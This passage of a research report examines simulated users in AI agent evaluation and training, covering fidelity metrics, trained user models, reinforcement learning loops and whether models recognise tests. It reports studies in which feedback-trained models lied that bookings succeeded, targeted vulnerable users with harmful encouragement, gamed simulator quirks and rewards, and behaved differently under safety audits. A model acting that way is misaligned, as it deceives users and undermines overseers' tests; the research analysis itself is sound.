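| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

A different simulator did best at each of the three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator was best at ranking agents, Sonnet 5 at reproducing the population, and Terra at preserving individuals. But Terra's simulated users included code in their messages about 3.5 times as often as real users. In one session, the real user complained that a game overlay wasn't updating, while Terra's simulated user told the agent which functions to fix.

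SimulatorArena's simulator reached a tau of 0.67 and Sonnet 5 reached 0.44. Assuming no ties, SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, and Sonnet 5 put 26. With so few agents, a difference of four pairs is weak evidence that one method is generally better, and the one-point difference in overall scores is even weaker evidence.

### How independent is the test?

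Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed both the defects and the suite that caught them all. They organised both around the same three levels, and the suite directly measures goals, requirements and manner, which some of the defects change. Its perfect score is therefore less surprising than it would be on defects chosen by someone else. Six of the defects came from problems in earlier research, so the team was less free to pick easy ones, but it still decided how to implement them.

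The detection rule also favours suites with many measures. If a suite had ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, it would flag a harmless change about 22% of the time. Most of the detections are too clear to be explained by such false alarms. The least certain is SWE-Together's detection for forgotten requirements, which has a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.035.

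Language models do most of the labelling. For the ranking measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both simulated and real users. The real users never rated the agents, so a high score shows agreement with Claude's reading of their reactions. As in the matchmaking study, using the same judge for both groups doesn't cancel errors that depend on style, such as mistaking curt messages for rejections.

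*UserProxyBench* checks a model judge of simulated users against recorded actions, which is rarely done. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to carry out a required action on the phone, but the judge still rated the simulated user as meeting every criterion in 23 of them.

The earlier suites were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had to adapt them to long projects with files and code. SimulatorArena was built for tutoring and writing, and the User-Sim Index for customer service. The index's result of zero covers only its behavioural part, without calibration error or ratings. When users wrote in a different style, that part still scored the normal population higher in 91% of draws, which is well above chance but below the required level.

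A shop can use the method without adopting anyone else's suite. It could instruct its simulated kettle owner to accept a refund for the lamp, run the same conversations with and without that instruction, and see whether its own checks detect the change.

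## Do better simulators close the gap?

Developers have tried to make simulated users more like people by choosing stronger models, writing better instructions, copying real users' habits and training models on real users' messages. Each method can make some behaviour more lifelike. It is less clear that these methods make agents' measured success rates more accurate, partly because a more lifelike user may depart from the script that the state check depends on.

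### Stronger models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their simulators' scores on the User-Sim Index with the underlying models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. GPT models with higher ratings tended to be better at playing users, but in other families the ratings predicted this poorly. Qwen3-235B has more than 30 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B but scored only slightly higher on the index (71.1 against 69.5), and both beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0).

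Training as an assistant may be part of the reason. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that better assistants make worse simulated users. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o kept to its role as the person seeking the answer only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

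Their full results are more mixed. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures. The larger of two Llama assistants also beat the smaller one on three, although two of those differences were negligible. The results show that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user, but they don't show that it is generally a worse one.

The choice of model still matters. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index and Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8. General leaderboards don't reliably show how well a model simulates users, so developers have to measure it directly.

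### Instructions based on human data

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the differences they had found by changing the simulator's prompt. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared the new prompt with the standard one on 25 airline and 25 shop tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
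|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
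| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt removed about half of the excess politeness and front-loading. But it also doubled the expressions of uncertainty, whose frequency had been about right, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration.

The drop in the index is weak evidence that such prompts do harm. Most of the drop came from the component for reactions to errors, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1. If the index had its usual six components, that fall accounts for 3.9 of the 6.3 points. The component depends on rare events. For example, if users sent eight messages per conversation, or 400 in total, the fall in emotional language from 1.3% to 0.7% would amount to only two or three messages.

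Calibration error is also unstable with so few tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini's error was 18 points on these 50 tasks but 10.2 on all 165. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the experiment small and say it doesn't rule out closing the gap through prompting.

### Exaggerated instructions

Models also follow the same instruction to very different degrees. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes "directive amplification", in which a simulator turns a brief description of a mood into a caricature. Some τ-bench scripts contain such descriptions, including one that says Mei Davis is in debt and sad. When both models were told they were "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now."

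| Simulator | Measure | With descriptions of behaviour | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Words expressing frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Words expressing frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% |

A test that includes an angry customer therefore changes when the tester changes the simulator, even if the script stays the same.

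Zhu, Tan and colleagues removed these descriptions from the τ-bench scripts and ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 with six simulators. The agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on the shop tasks and hardly changed on the airline tasks. They conclude that the descriptions make the shop tasks artificially difficult.

But exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's success rate rose most with GPT-4o as the user, from 60.5% to 77.2%, and GPT-4o hardly exaggerated. The researchers used a language model to separate descriptions of behaviour from the task, and it may have removed other sources of difficulty. For example, Mei's instruction to keep her messages very brief makes her harder to serve even if the simulator doesn't exaggerate it.

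### Profiles from real conversations

As a remedy, Zhu, Tan and colleagues replaced invented descriptions with habits observed in real users. From the WildChat collection, they selected 21,637 conversations between GPT-4o and 7,311 people. GPT-4o then described each person's style in up to 15 commands with quoted examples, which produced 7,275 profiles. One profile tells the simulator to use "hmm" when hesitating and quotes messages in which the person did so, to show how strong the habit should be.

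The researchers took 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o play the user, pursuing the same goals with and without a profile of the real person. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. With the profile, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

The match rates behind these averages varied widely across the five respects. Technical knowledge matched in about 93% of cases with or without a profile. For the other four (personality, writing style, information sharing and pace), profiles raised the average match rate from about 7% to 33%, but the judge still found a mismatch in about two thirds of cases.

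Some of the improvement may come from information about the test conversations. The researchers removed quotations from the conversation the simulator was about to imitate, but kept the commands GPT-4o had written after reading it. Only 70 of the 600 cases used a profile based entirely on other conversations. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, simulated the users and judged the results, so the match rate partly reflects which features of style GPT-4o detects.

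The researchers then assigned profiles at random to the simulated customers in τ-bench. Across the six simulators, the agent's average success rate fell from 68.4% to 64.9% on the shop tasks and from 48.3% to 45.1% on the airline tasks. The researchers interpret this as a realistic stress test, but they had no human results for the same agent, so it isn't clear that the lower rates are more accurate.

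The shop result also depends heavily on gpt-oss-20b. The agent's success rate fell by 15.5 points with that model, but according to the paper, the model ignores the type of message that contained the profile, so the profile is very unlikely to have caused the drop. Without gpt-oss-20b, the average drop would be only 1.1 points in the shop but 5.3 on the airline tasks.

### Training a model to be the user

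An assistant model learns to predict the assistant's reply to a user. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles to create UserLM, which learns to predict what the user writes next. They used 343,951 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise the user's goal in each. From this goal g and the earlier messages, the model learns the probability of the user's next message:

P(uₜ | g, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

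Here, u stands for the user's messages and a for the assistant's. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction is an end-of-conversation marker, so the model also learns when people stop writing.

The summaries are deliberately vague. They include a goal so that a tester can direct the simulator towards a task, but they leave out some details so that the simulator doesn't merely repeat the summary.

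The researchers measured how well the model predicts real users' messages by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word or word fragment that the person actually wrote, and N is the number of fragments. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely options. On conversations from a different collection, the version of UserLM with 8 billion parameters scored 7.4, and a Llama assistant of the same size scored 36.3. UserLM also ended conversations at much more human points than GPT-4o, which almost never ended them.

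Naous and colleagues then had UserLM and GPT-4o bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to an assistant, which also ran on GPT-4o. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They call the lower figure a more realistic estimate, but the results by type of task suggest another explanation for much of the difference:

| Tasks | Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM as user |
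|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Share of the task's facts mentioned | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Mathematics | Tasks solved | 85% | 46% |
| Programming | Share of the task's facts mentioned | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming | Tasks solved | 70% | 63% |

UserLM left out nearly a quarter of the facts in the mathematics tasks, where every fact was necessary, and no assistant can reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. In the programming tasks, where the two simulators revealed about the same share of the facts, the assistant's success rate fell by only seven points.

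The researchers caused some of UserLM's reticence. They discarded messages over 25 words because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem, and they prevented the model from ending the conversation. People didn't attempt the same tasks, so the study can't show which simulator gave the more accurate result.

### Why trained users struggle with scripts

On τ-bench, UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complicated scripts, which is plausible given its training. UserLM learned to work from vague goals and supply the details itself, but a τ-bench script fixes the names, order numbers and preferences. Style was supposed to be UserLM's strength, yet its style was no closer to people's than GPT-4o's was (30.8 against 31.5). UserLM learned from messages people wrote to ChatGPT, and they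 may write differently to an airline.

Closer guidance doesn't necessarily help. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) gave simulators a separate instruction for each message and had a model judge rate how well the messages carried out the intention and fitted the conversation. UserLM scored about 45 with or without the instructions, and GPT-4o scored 81 even without them.

Other researchers train simulators to reproduce the thinking behind a message as well as its wording. *HumanLM* (2026) assesses whether a simulated reply matches the real person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. On its news test, HumanLM averaged 12.7, compared with 8.9 for an ordinary Qwen model and 6.2 for a model trained only to imitate replies. Training a model to imitate replies can evidently make it worse at reproducing what a person thinks. But a version of HumanLM trained on opinions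 had the lowest index of the four specialised models (46.9) on τ-bench, where knowing what someone is likely to think about a topic is little help in returning the right item.

In *Thinking Alignment of Scenario-Oriented User Simulation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues add reconstructions of the user's private reasoning to 51,000 conversations. They also describe the situation and the user's goals to keep the simulator under control. Because the reasoning is reconstructed, a simulator could learn a plausible explanation for a message instead of the real one.

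A trained simulator must also respond sensibly to agents unlike those in its training data. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes a direct test, in which researchers train a simulator only on conversations with a good agent and then have it talk to a bad one. If the simulator has learned how people react, and not just how satisfied customers write, the frustration it expresses should rise about as much as real users' did.

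### Customers who refuse, digress or hold back

Designers can also make a simulated user less cooperative. In one τ-bench script, the customer must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. A general instruction to be difficult is less precise. It can correct the simulator's average behavior without making it resist at the right moments, as happened when Chen told the matchmaking simulator that it might lose interest.

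Training can also make a simulator harder to divert. When an assistant tried to change the subject, UserLM kept to its original request in 95% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. But Naous and colleagues also found that UserLM added its own demands in 43.8% of the mathematics and programming conversations, while GPT-4o did so in 1.1%. In one case, it asked for a function to be called "rabbit". Real users make arbitrary demands like this, but an automatic test written for the original task may reject an answer that meets them.

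Disclosure is easier to control. AppWorld-UL's stored answers almost entirely prevent simulated users from front-loading information, but they don't accurately represent customers, who often volunteer some facts and forget others.

A less forthcoming user doesn't always lower an agent's score. Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet, playing a customer, tended to reveal information the script told it to withhold. Terse profiles made it withhold that information, and the agent's success rate on the shop tasks rose from 72.8% to 76.3%.

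### What would a score of 95 mean?

A score of 95 on the User-Sim Index would not prove that a simulator was indistinguishable from a person, because a developer could reach it largely by matching word counts. The best simulator that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7.

Four of the index's six components come from word lists and search patterns. A simulator that reproduced every human frequency exactly would score 100 on all four. Suppose its calibration score was 91.9, the same as between groups of people, and its ratings of the agent scored 78.3, the best result in the study's main comparison. Its index would be

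(4 × 100 + 91.9 + 78.3) / 6 = 95.0

The patterns are also crude. The word "instead" can count as a change of approach, so a customer who wants a red suitcase instead of a blue one may appear to be reacting to an error. A program could match the frequencies by adding "please" to some messages and cutting others to three words, without making any customer's decisions more realistic.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that word matching is approximate. They also warn against training a simulator on the same human conversations used to score it, and recommend testing it with different users and tasks from those used to improve it. To interpret a score of 95, a buyer would need to see the six components separately and know which conversations the developer had used to improve the simulator. A version of the index without the survey ratings averages only five components, so its scores aren't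 directly comparable with those of the full index.

### Realism and control

Giving a simulator a goal can itself make its behaviour less natural. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares the length of real WildChat conversations with simulated ones:

| User | Average number of turns |
|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 |
| Trained model with no added control | 3.55 |
| Trained model with a persona and goal | 6.01 |
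| Prompted model with a persona and goal | 7.85 |
| Prompted model with a scenario | 8.62 |
| Prompted model with a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 |

The length limit brings the simulator's number of turns close to that of real conversations, but it doesn't reproduce how people distribute their words across messages. The longest message in a real conversation averaged 252 words, compared with 160 for the simulator with the limit.

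Greater realism can make a simulator depart from the task's script. In one of the airline tasks run by Zhu, Tan and colleagues, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The simulator gave both reservation codes when it had no profile, but with a terse profile it told the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In the task that required the customer to insist five times, a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt, and the agent failed the task because it did what the customer had asked.

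The researchers contributed to this conflict by telling the simulator that style took "HIGHEST priority". The first failure is still a reasonable test of the agent, because the agent could have asked which reservations the customer meant. The second failure is weak evidence about the agent, since the customer's wishes no longer matched the goal state.

A measured success rate mixes these cases:

measured success = (1 − q) × p + q × r

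where q is the share of runs in which the user breaks the script, p is the agent's success rate in the other runs, and r is its success rate when the script is broken. Suppose an agent would succeed with 65% of real customers:

| Simulator | q | p | r | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and obedient | 4% | 75% | 25% | 73% |
| Lifelike but unreliable | 30% | 65% | 15% | 50% |

The lifelike simulator is exactly right when it keeps to the script, but its overall estimate of the agent's success rate is off by 15 points, compared with 8 for the less realistic simulator. A tester who looked only at the overall rates would choose the less realistic simulator, which does predict this agent's success better.

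Discarding the broken runs would fix the example, but it could make an agent look better than it is if the agent confused users into breaking the script. Testers can instead report each agent's number of broken runs alongside its success rate.

Another approach lets the model choose the wording while a program controls the facts, much as the mock phone does in τ²-bench. For instance, a program could check that the terse customer's message contains both reservation codes before sending it. This would protect the state check, but it would also remove an ambiguity that real customers create, so the agent would lose the chance to ask which reservations to cancel.

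## What happens when agents are trained on simulated users or can recognise them?

Developers also use simulated users to train agents. The agent practises on thousands of simulated conversations, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A test with the same simulator is then harder to interpret, because the agent may have adapted to that simulator.

### Why a good measure can fail after training

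Suppose an agent handles refunds correctly for 60% of real customers and 70% of simulated ones. Training raises the simulated rate to 85%. Five of the extra 15 points come from asking better questions, which also helps real customers. The other ten come from repeating the request for an order number, which always works on simulated customers. The agent now succeeds with 65% of real customers, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. A shop that relied on the gap it measured before training would expect 75%.

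An untrained agent may benefit from such a peculiarity by chance, but training reinforces behaviour that exploits it, because the reward is the same however the agent earns it. Mistakes that the agent can provoke in the simulator matter more than random ones, which average out over many runs. An agent trained on Chen's simulated parents, who showed too much interest after a sales pitch, would probably learn to pitch more.

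Agents could learn through training to exploit a rule in *UserBench*, a travel-planning test (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The simulated user reveals a preference when the agent asks about it, but also after a fixed number of turns without progress. Of the preferences each model learned, Qwen3-8B got 61% in the second way and GPT-4o got 12%. These figures show that an agent can get information by stalling, which would annoy a real traveller, but they don't show exploitation, because neither model had trained on the test.

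### One training loop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. The models first imitated about 2,000 example conversations to learn how to use tools. The main training then repeated these steps:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, with GPT-4o as the customer and a working database.
2. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.
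3. The program compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task.
4. It adjusts the model to make the agent's words and tool calls from the better attempts more likely, and those from the worse attempts less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns almost nothing from the task. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when a small Qwen model made five attempts at each τ²-bench task, all five had the same result in 76% of groups early in training. They added a reward for questions whose answers changed the agent's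 next action.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed τ-bench's information check because it hindered the agent from learning to use the tools. In Mei Davis's task, an agent could therefore earn the full reward without telling her both amounts. The table shows the success rates of their largest model, with GPT-4.1 as the customer:

| Tests | Untrained | After imitation | After training with simulated users |
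|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The agent was trained on the same shop and airline tasks it was tested on, so those gains are weak evidence that it would handle new requests better. On the telecom tasks, which were new to it, the trained agent beat the untrained one by only 3.5 points. The two smaller models gained 3.5 and 2.7 points. Chance could explain any one of these differences, although all three were improvements.

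During training, the agents also became less likely to transfer customers to a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to avoid tools that contribute little. The reward could also explain the change. When a task calls for a change to the database, a transfer and a botched change both earn 0, so the agent loses nothing by attempting something it can't do, even though a real shop would usually prefer the transfer.

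### Gains with other simulators

If an agent has only learned the peculiarities of one simulator, its gains from training should shrink with another. *UserRL* (2025), from the group that built UserBench, tested this in eight environments, including travel planning, guessing games and tasks from τ-bench. Five were used for training, and the other three appeared only in the tests. The simulated user was Qwen3-32B in the main training and GPT-4o in the tests. After training, a small Qwen model's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53.

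GPT-4o had also played the user in the example conversations that the agent first learned to imitate, so it was not entirely new to the agent. The agent improved mostly in the environments used in training. Its score in travel planning rose from 0.14 to 0.51, but its score in a search environment kept out of training hardly changed (0.856 to 0.864).

Kong and colleagues trained an agent with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. On τ²-bench, the agent's success rate rose from 17.3% to 21.5% when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o mini. The agent evidently didn't depend on GPT-4o mini, but a more competent simulated user may help any agent. Showing that the gain from training carried over would also require the untrained agent's results with GPT-4.1.

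*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained with two different simulators, GPT-5.5 and the paper's own model, also called MIMESIS. That model was trained on human conversations and on 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. When tested with nine other simulators in UserRL's environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

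This is good evidence that MIMESIS was the better simulator for training agents that will interact with other simulators, but weaker evidence about agents that will interact with people. Phan and colleagues also report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of people on τ-bench and with 82% to 84% of users simulated by three leading models. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for an agent based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap may reflect GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

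MIMESIS also ranked last of the six simulators in the fidelity tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, which used long projects with files and code. A simulator can apparently be useful for training agents on some tasks but imitate users poorly in others.

### Gains with people

Few of these experiments involved people. *UserRL* replaced GPT-4o with people in two guessing games. In one, the agent asks questions to find out what the user has in mind. The smaller trained agent solved 32 of 41 puzzles with people and 25 with GPT-4o. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, for example that an event was in the past "but not that far", while GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe. Unlike in customer service, the simulated user was less helpful than people. The untrained agent didn't play with people, so the result doesn't show that training helped.

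Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the most informative comparison. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on people's messages from WildChat. Two judge models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation, and these scores were used as the reward.

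The researchers then tested the assistants with several simulators and with 283 people. Participants worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement, and at each turn chose between replies from two assistants.

| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing simulator | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
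| Judges' score with the WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Judges' score with a newer WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and by 12 points with simulators not used in training, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. An assistant that scores higher with new simulators may therefore be no better liked by people.

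The two trained assistants also scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator (88.5 and 88.7), although people who compared them directly chose the one trained with the WildChat simulator 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have concluded that the choice of training simulator made no difference.

Some of the inflated scores may come from the assistants learning what the judges like rather than what the simulator accepts. But both assistants had the same judges, so this alone can't explain why one did better with people. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant with each simulator, so chance differences in training could explain part of the result.

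It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to customer service. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the choice of simulator made the largest difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong. A refund request also has a right answer, but the agent has to get the facts from the customer first. Suh and colleagues leave tasks like those in τ-bench to future work.

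### Training on users' approval

A developer can also let the simulated user set the reward, for example with a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from this. The researchers began with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

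In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded, ignored the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another set, users discussed problems such as substance abuse with the model as if it were a therapist. Some gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, and it learned to do so.

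Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from background information in the conversation and give them that encouragement. It behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over many users could easily hide such behaviour, because 98% of users would be unharmed even if the model harmed everyone in the other 2%.

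Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The second remedy used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

Because the researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users, the experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit people who reward harmful behaviour, but not how common such people are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic and that they didn't test with real users. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are old and small by current standards.

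Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. More recently, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) examined a milder set-up, in which simulated users praise every answer and accept refusals, and the model is continuously updated on their feedback. These users don't reward manipulation, so any harm would have to come from the repeated updates.

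### What each kind of reward leaves open

A reward based on approval depends on what the user believes at the time of rating, while one based on a state check depends on what the database contains, so under a state check an agent gains nothing by promising a refund and not paying it. But the agent can still lie without losing reward. In the booking example, the tool was broken, so the correct final state contained no booking. An agent would have left the database unchanged and earned the same reward whether it admitted the error, claimed success or talked the user out of the trip.

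State-based training also lets an agent skip any step that the database doesn't record. Asking for consent before a refund takes an extra turn and gives the customer a chance to say something confusing. If the simulated customer never objects to an unapproved refund, the agent may score slightly higher by not asking. This is an inference from the reward, since the MUA-RL results don't include how often its agents asked for consent.

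Errors in the answer key also become more serious in training. A faulty goal state that would only make a test result wrong now reinforces the wrong behaviour in the agent. Cuadron and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. MUA-RL trained on the full original set of tasks, so it probably rewarded some of these violations.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

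An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, even if it has never trained on simulated users. Researchers have studied this mainly in safety audits, which look for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. One widely used audit tool is Petri, originally developed at Anthropic. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an "auditor" model starts from a short description of a scenario, invents the user, conducts the conversation and simulates the tools. A judge model then scores the result. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

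One way to measure recognition is to count how often a model states in its reasoning that it is being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't express. Another way is the realism win rate. A judge model sees an audit and a real conversation and has to pick the real one, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the audit. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

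Audits have been easy to spot by the second measure. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports an initial win rate of 4.6% for audits that checked whether a coding agent would cheat, meaning that the judge identified the audit more than 95% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate to 32.8%.

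These figures don't show how often a model would recognise an audit in practice, because the judge compares the audit with a real conversation and knows that one of the two is a test. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* also says it is unclear whether judging with or without a second transcript better reflects the kind of awareness that matters.

### The role of the user's wording

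A test can still be recognisable as a test when the simulated user's first message looks real. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes giving Petri's auditor a model that imitated people's messages from WildChat. The first message's win rate against real ones rose from 23% to 47%, so the judge could hardly tell them apart, but the win rate for whole audits did not improve.

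The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases before the change and 7% after, but still noted that the conversations tested a harmful theme and followed a tidy story. Harmful themes are an unreliable clue because they also made the judge suspicious of real conversations. Tidy stories rarely did, so a natural course of events may matter more than natural sentences.

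Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore distinguishes avoidable clues, such as implausible user behaviour or inconsistent tool results, from those that a scenario needs. For example, an audit of how a model uses sensitive information has to give the model some. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a model that flags implausible messages for the auditor to revise. Together, these changes produced a median relative reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models wrote that they were being tested, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5%.

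In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist et al., 2026), the simulator drafts several possible actions and prompts a copy of the model under test for ways to make them more like real use.

Testers can also start from real conversations. OpenAI has built evaluations from production data, and the reference site Longterm Wiki reports that models show "far lower" awareness of being tested in them, though it is a secondary source and gives no figure. The conversation is real until the new model replies. After that, the recorded user's next message may no longer fit, as with the kettle refund, so the tester must either judge a single reply or let a simulator continue.

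### Does recognition change behaviour?

When Anthropic made Petri more realistic, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this was mainly because the opportunities were too hard to notice in the new scenarios. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often models cheated.

Other studies do find a change, but not always in the same direction. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites Anthropic's reports that reducing awareness of testing increased misaligned behaviour in Claude models. In some other companies' models, less awareness was associated with less concerning behaviour. Evaluators therefore can't correct a safety test's results by assuming that models always behave better when they recognise the test.

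### Ordinary customer-service tests

All these measurements concern safety audits. A conversation about a leaking kettle has no harmful theme, so an agent has one fewer clue that it is in a test, and the simulated customer's style may matter more. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play a customer, it used long dashes far more often than people did. A program could use such differences to separate most simulated customers from real ones, but that doesn't mean an agent notices them or acts on them.

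An agent that recognises tests seems more likely to behave differently in steps that take extra effort, such as checking identity or asking for consent, than in paying the right refund, since it has no obvious reason to pay the wrong one when it thinks the customer is real. As an invented example, suppose an agent asks for consent before 98% of refunds when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate will be 94%, four points above the rate for real customers. None of the customer-service studies described here measured such an effect.

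An agent could also treat real customers differently from simulated ones without recognising which are which. If it was trained only on polite, complete messages, it may handle "Wrong reservation" badly because it has rarely seen a message like that. A shop could test for both problems by rewriting its simulated customers' messages in the style of real ones, keeping the facts the same. If the agent then asked for consent less often, the shop would know that wording affects the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent had recognised the simulated customers or had seen too few realistic messages in training.

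## When can an acceptance decision rest on simulation?

A company makes an acceptance decision when it releases, buys or keeps an agent because of its test results. The evidence it needs depends on what it is deciding. The kettle shop, for example, might use simulated customers in four decisions:

| Decision | What simulation can provide | What the shop also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an update has broken something | Failures to investigate | Staff to confirm them |
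| Which of two agents to buy | A provisional ranking | A check with people that the simulator doesn't favour one agent |
| Whether an agent reaches a promised success rate | Extra precision, if simulated results predict human ones | Results from a representative sample of people |
| Whether serious harm is rare enough | Examples of how harm could happen | Safeguards and data on real customers |

### Catching a fault after an update

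Simulation is most useful for finding faults. Suppose the shop moves its agent to a new model and runs the old and new versions on the same 500 tasks. In one conversation, the new version refunds the lamp instead of the kettle. Staff can read the conversation to check that the simulated customer asked for the kettle, then look up the refund. If a real customer could plausibly have sent the same messages, the shop has found a fault, and it doesn't need to know how many customers write like that.

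A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it shows only that the agent handled one wording of one request. Another owner of a leaking kettle might phrase the request in a way that triggers the fault. A confirmed failure can therefore justify holding back an update, but even 500 passes can't show that the update is free of faults.

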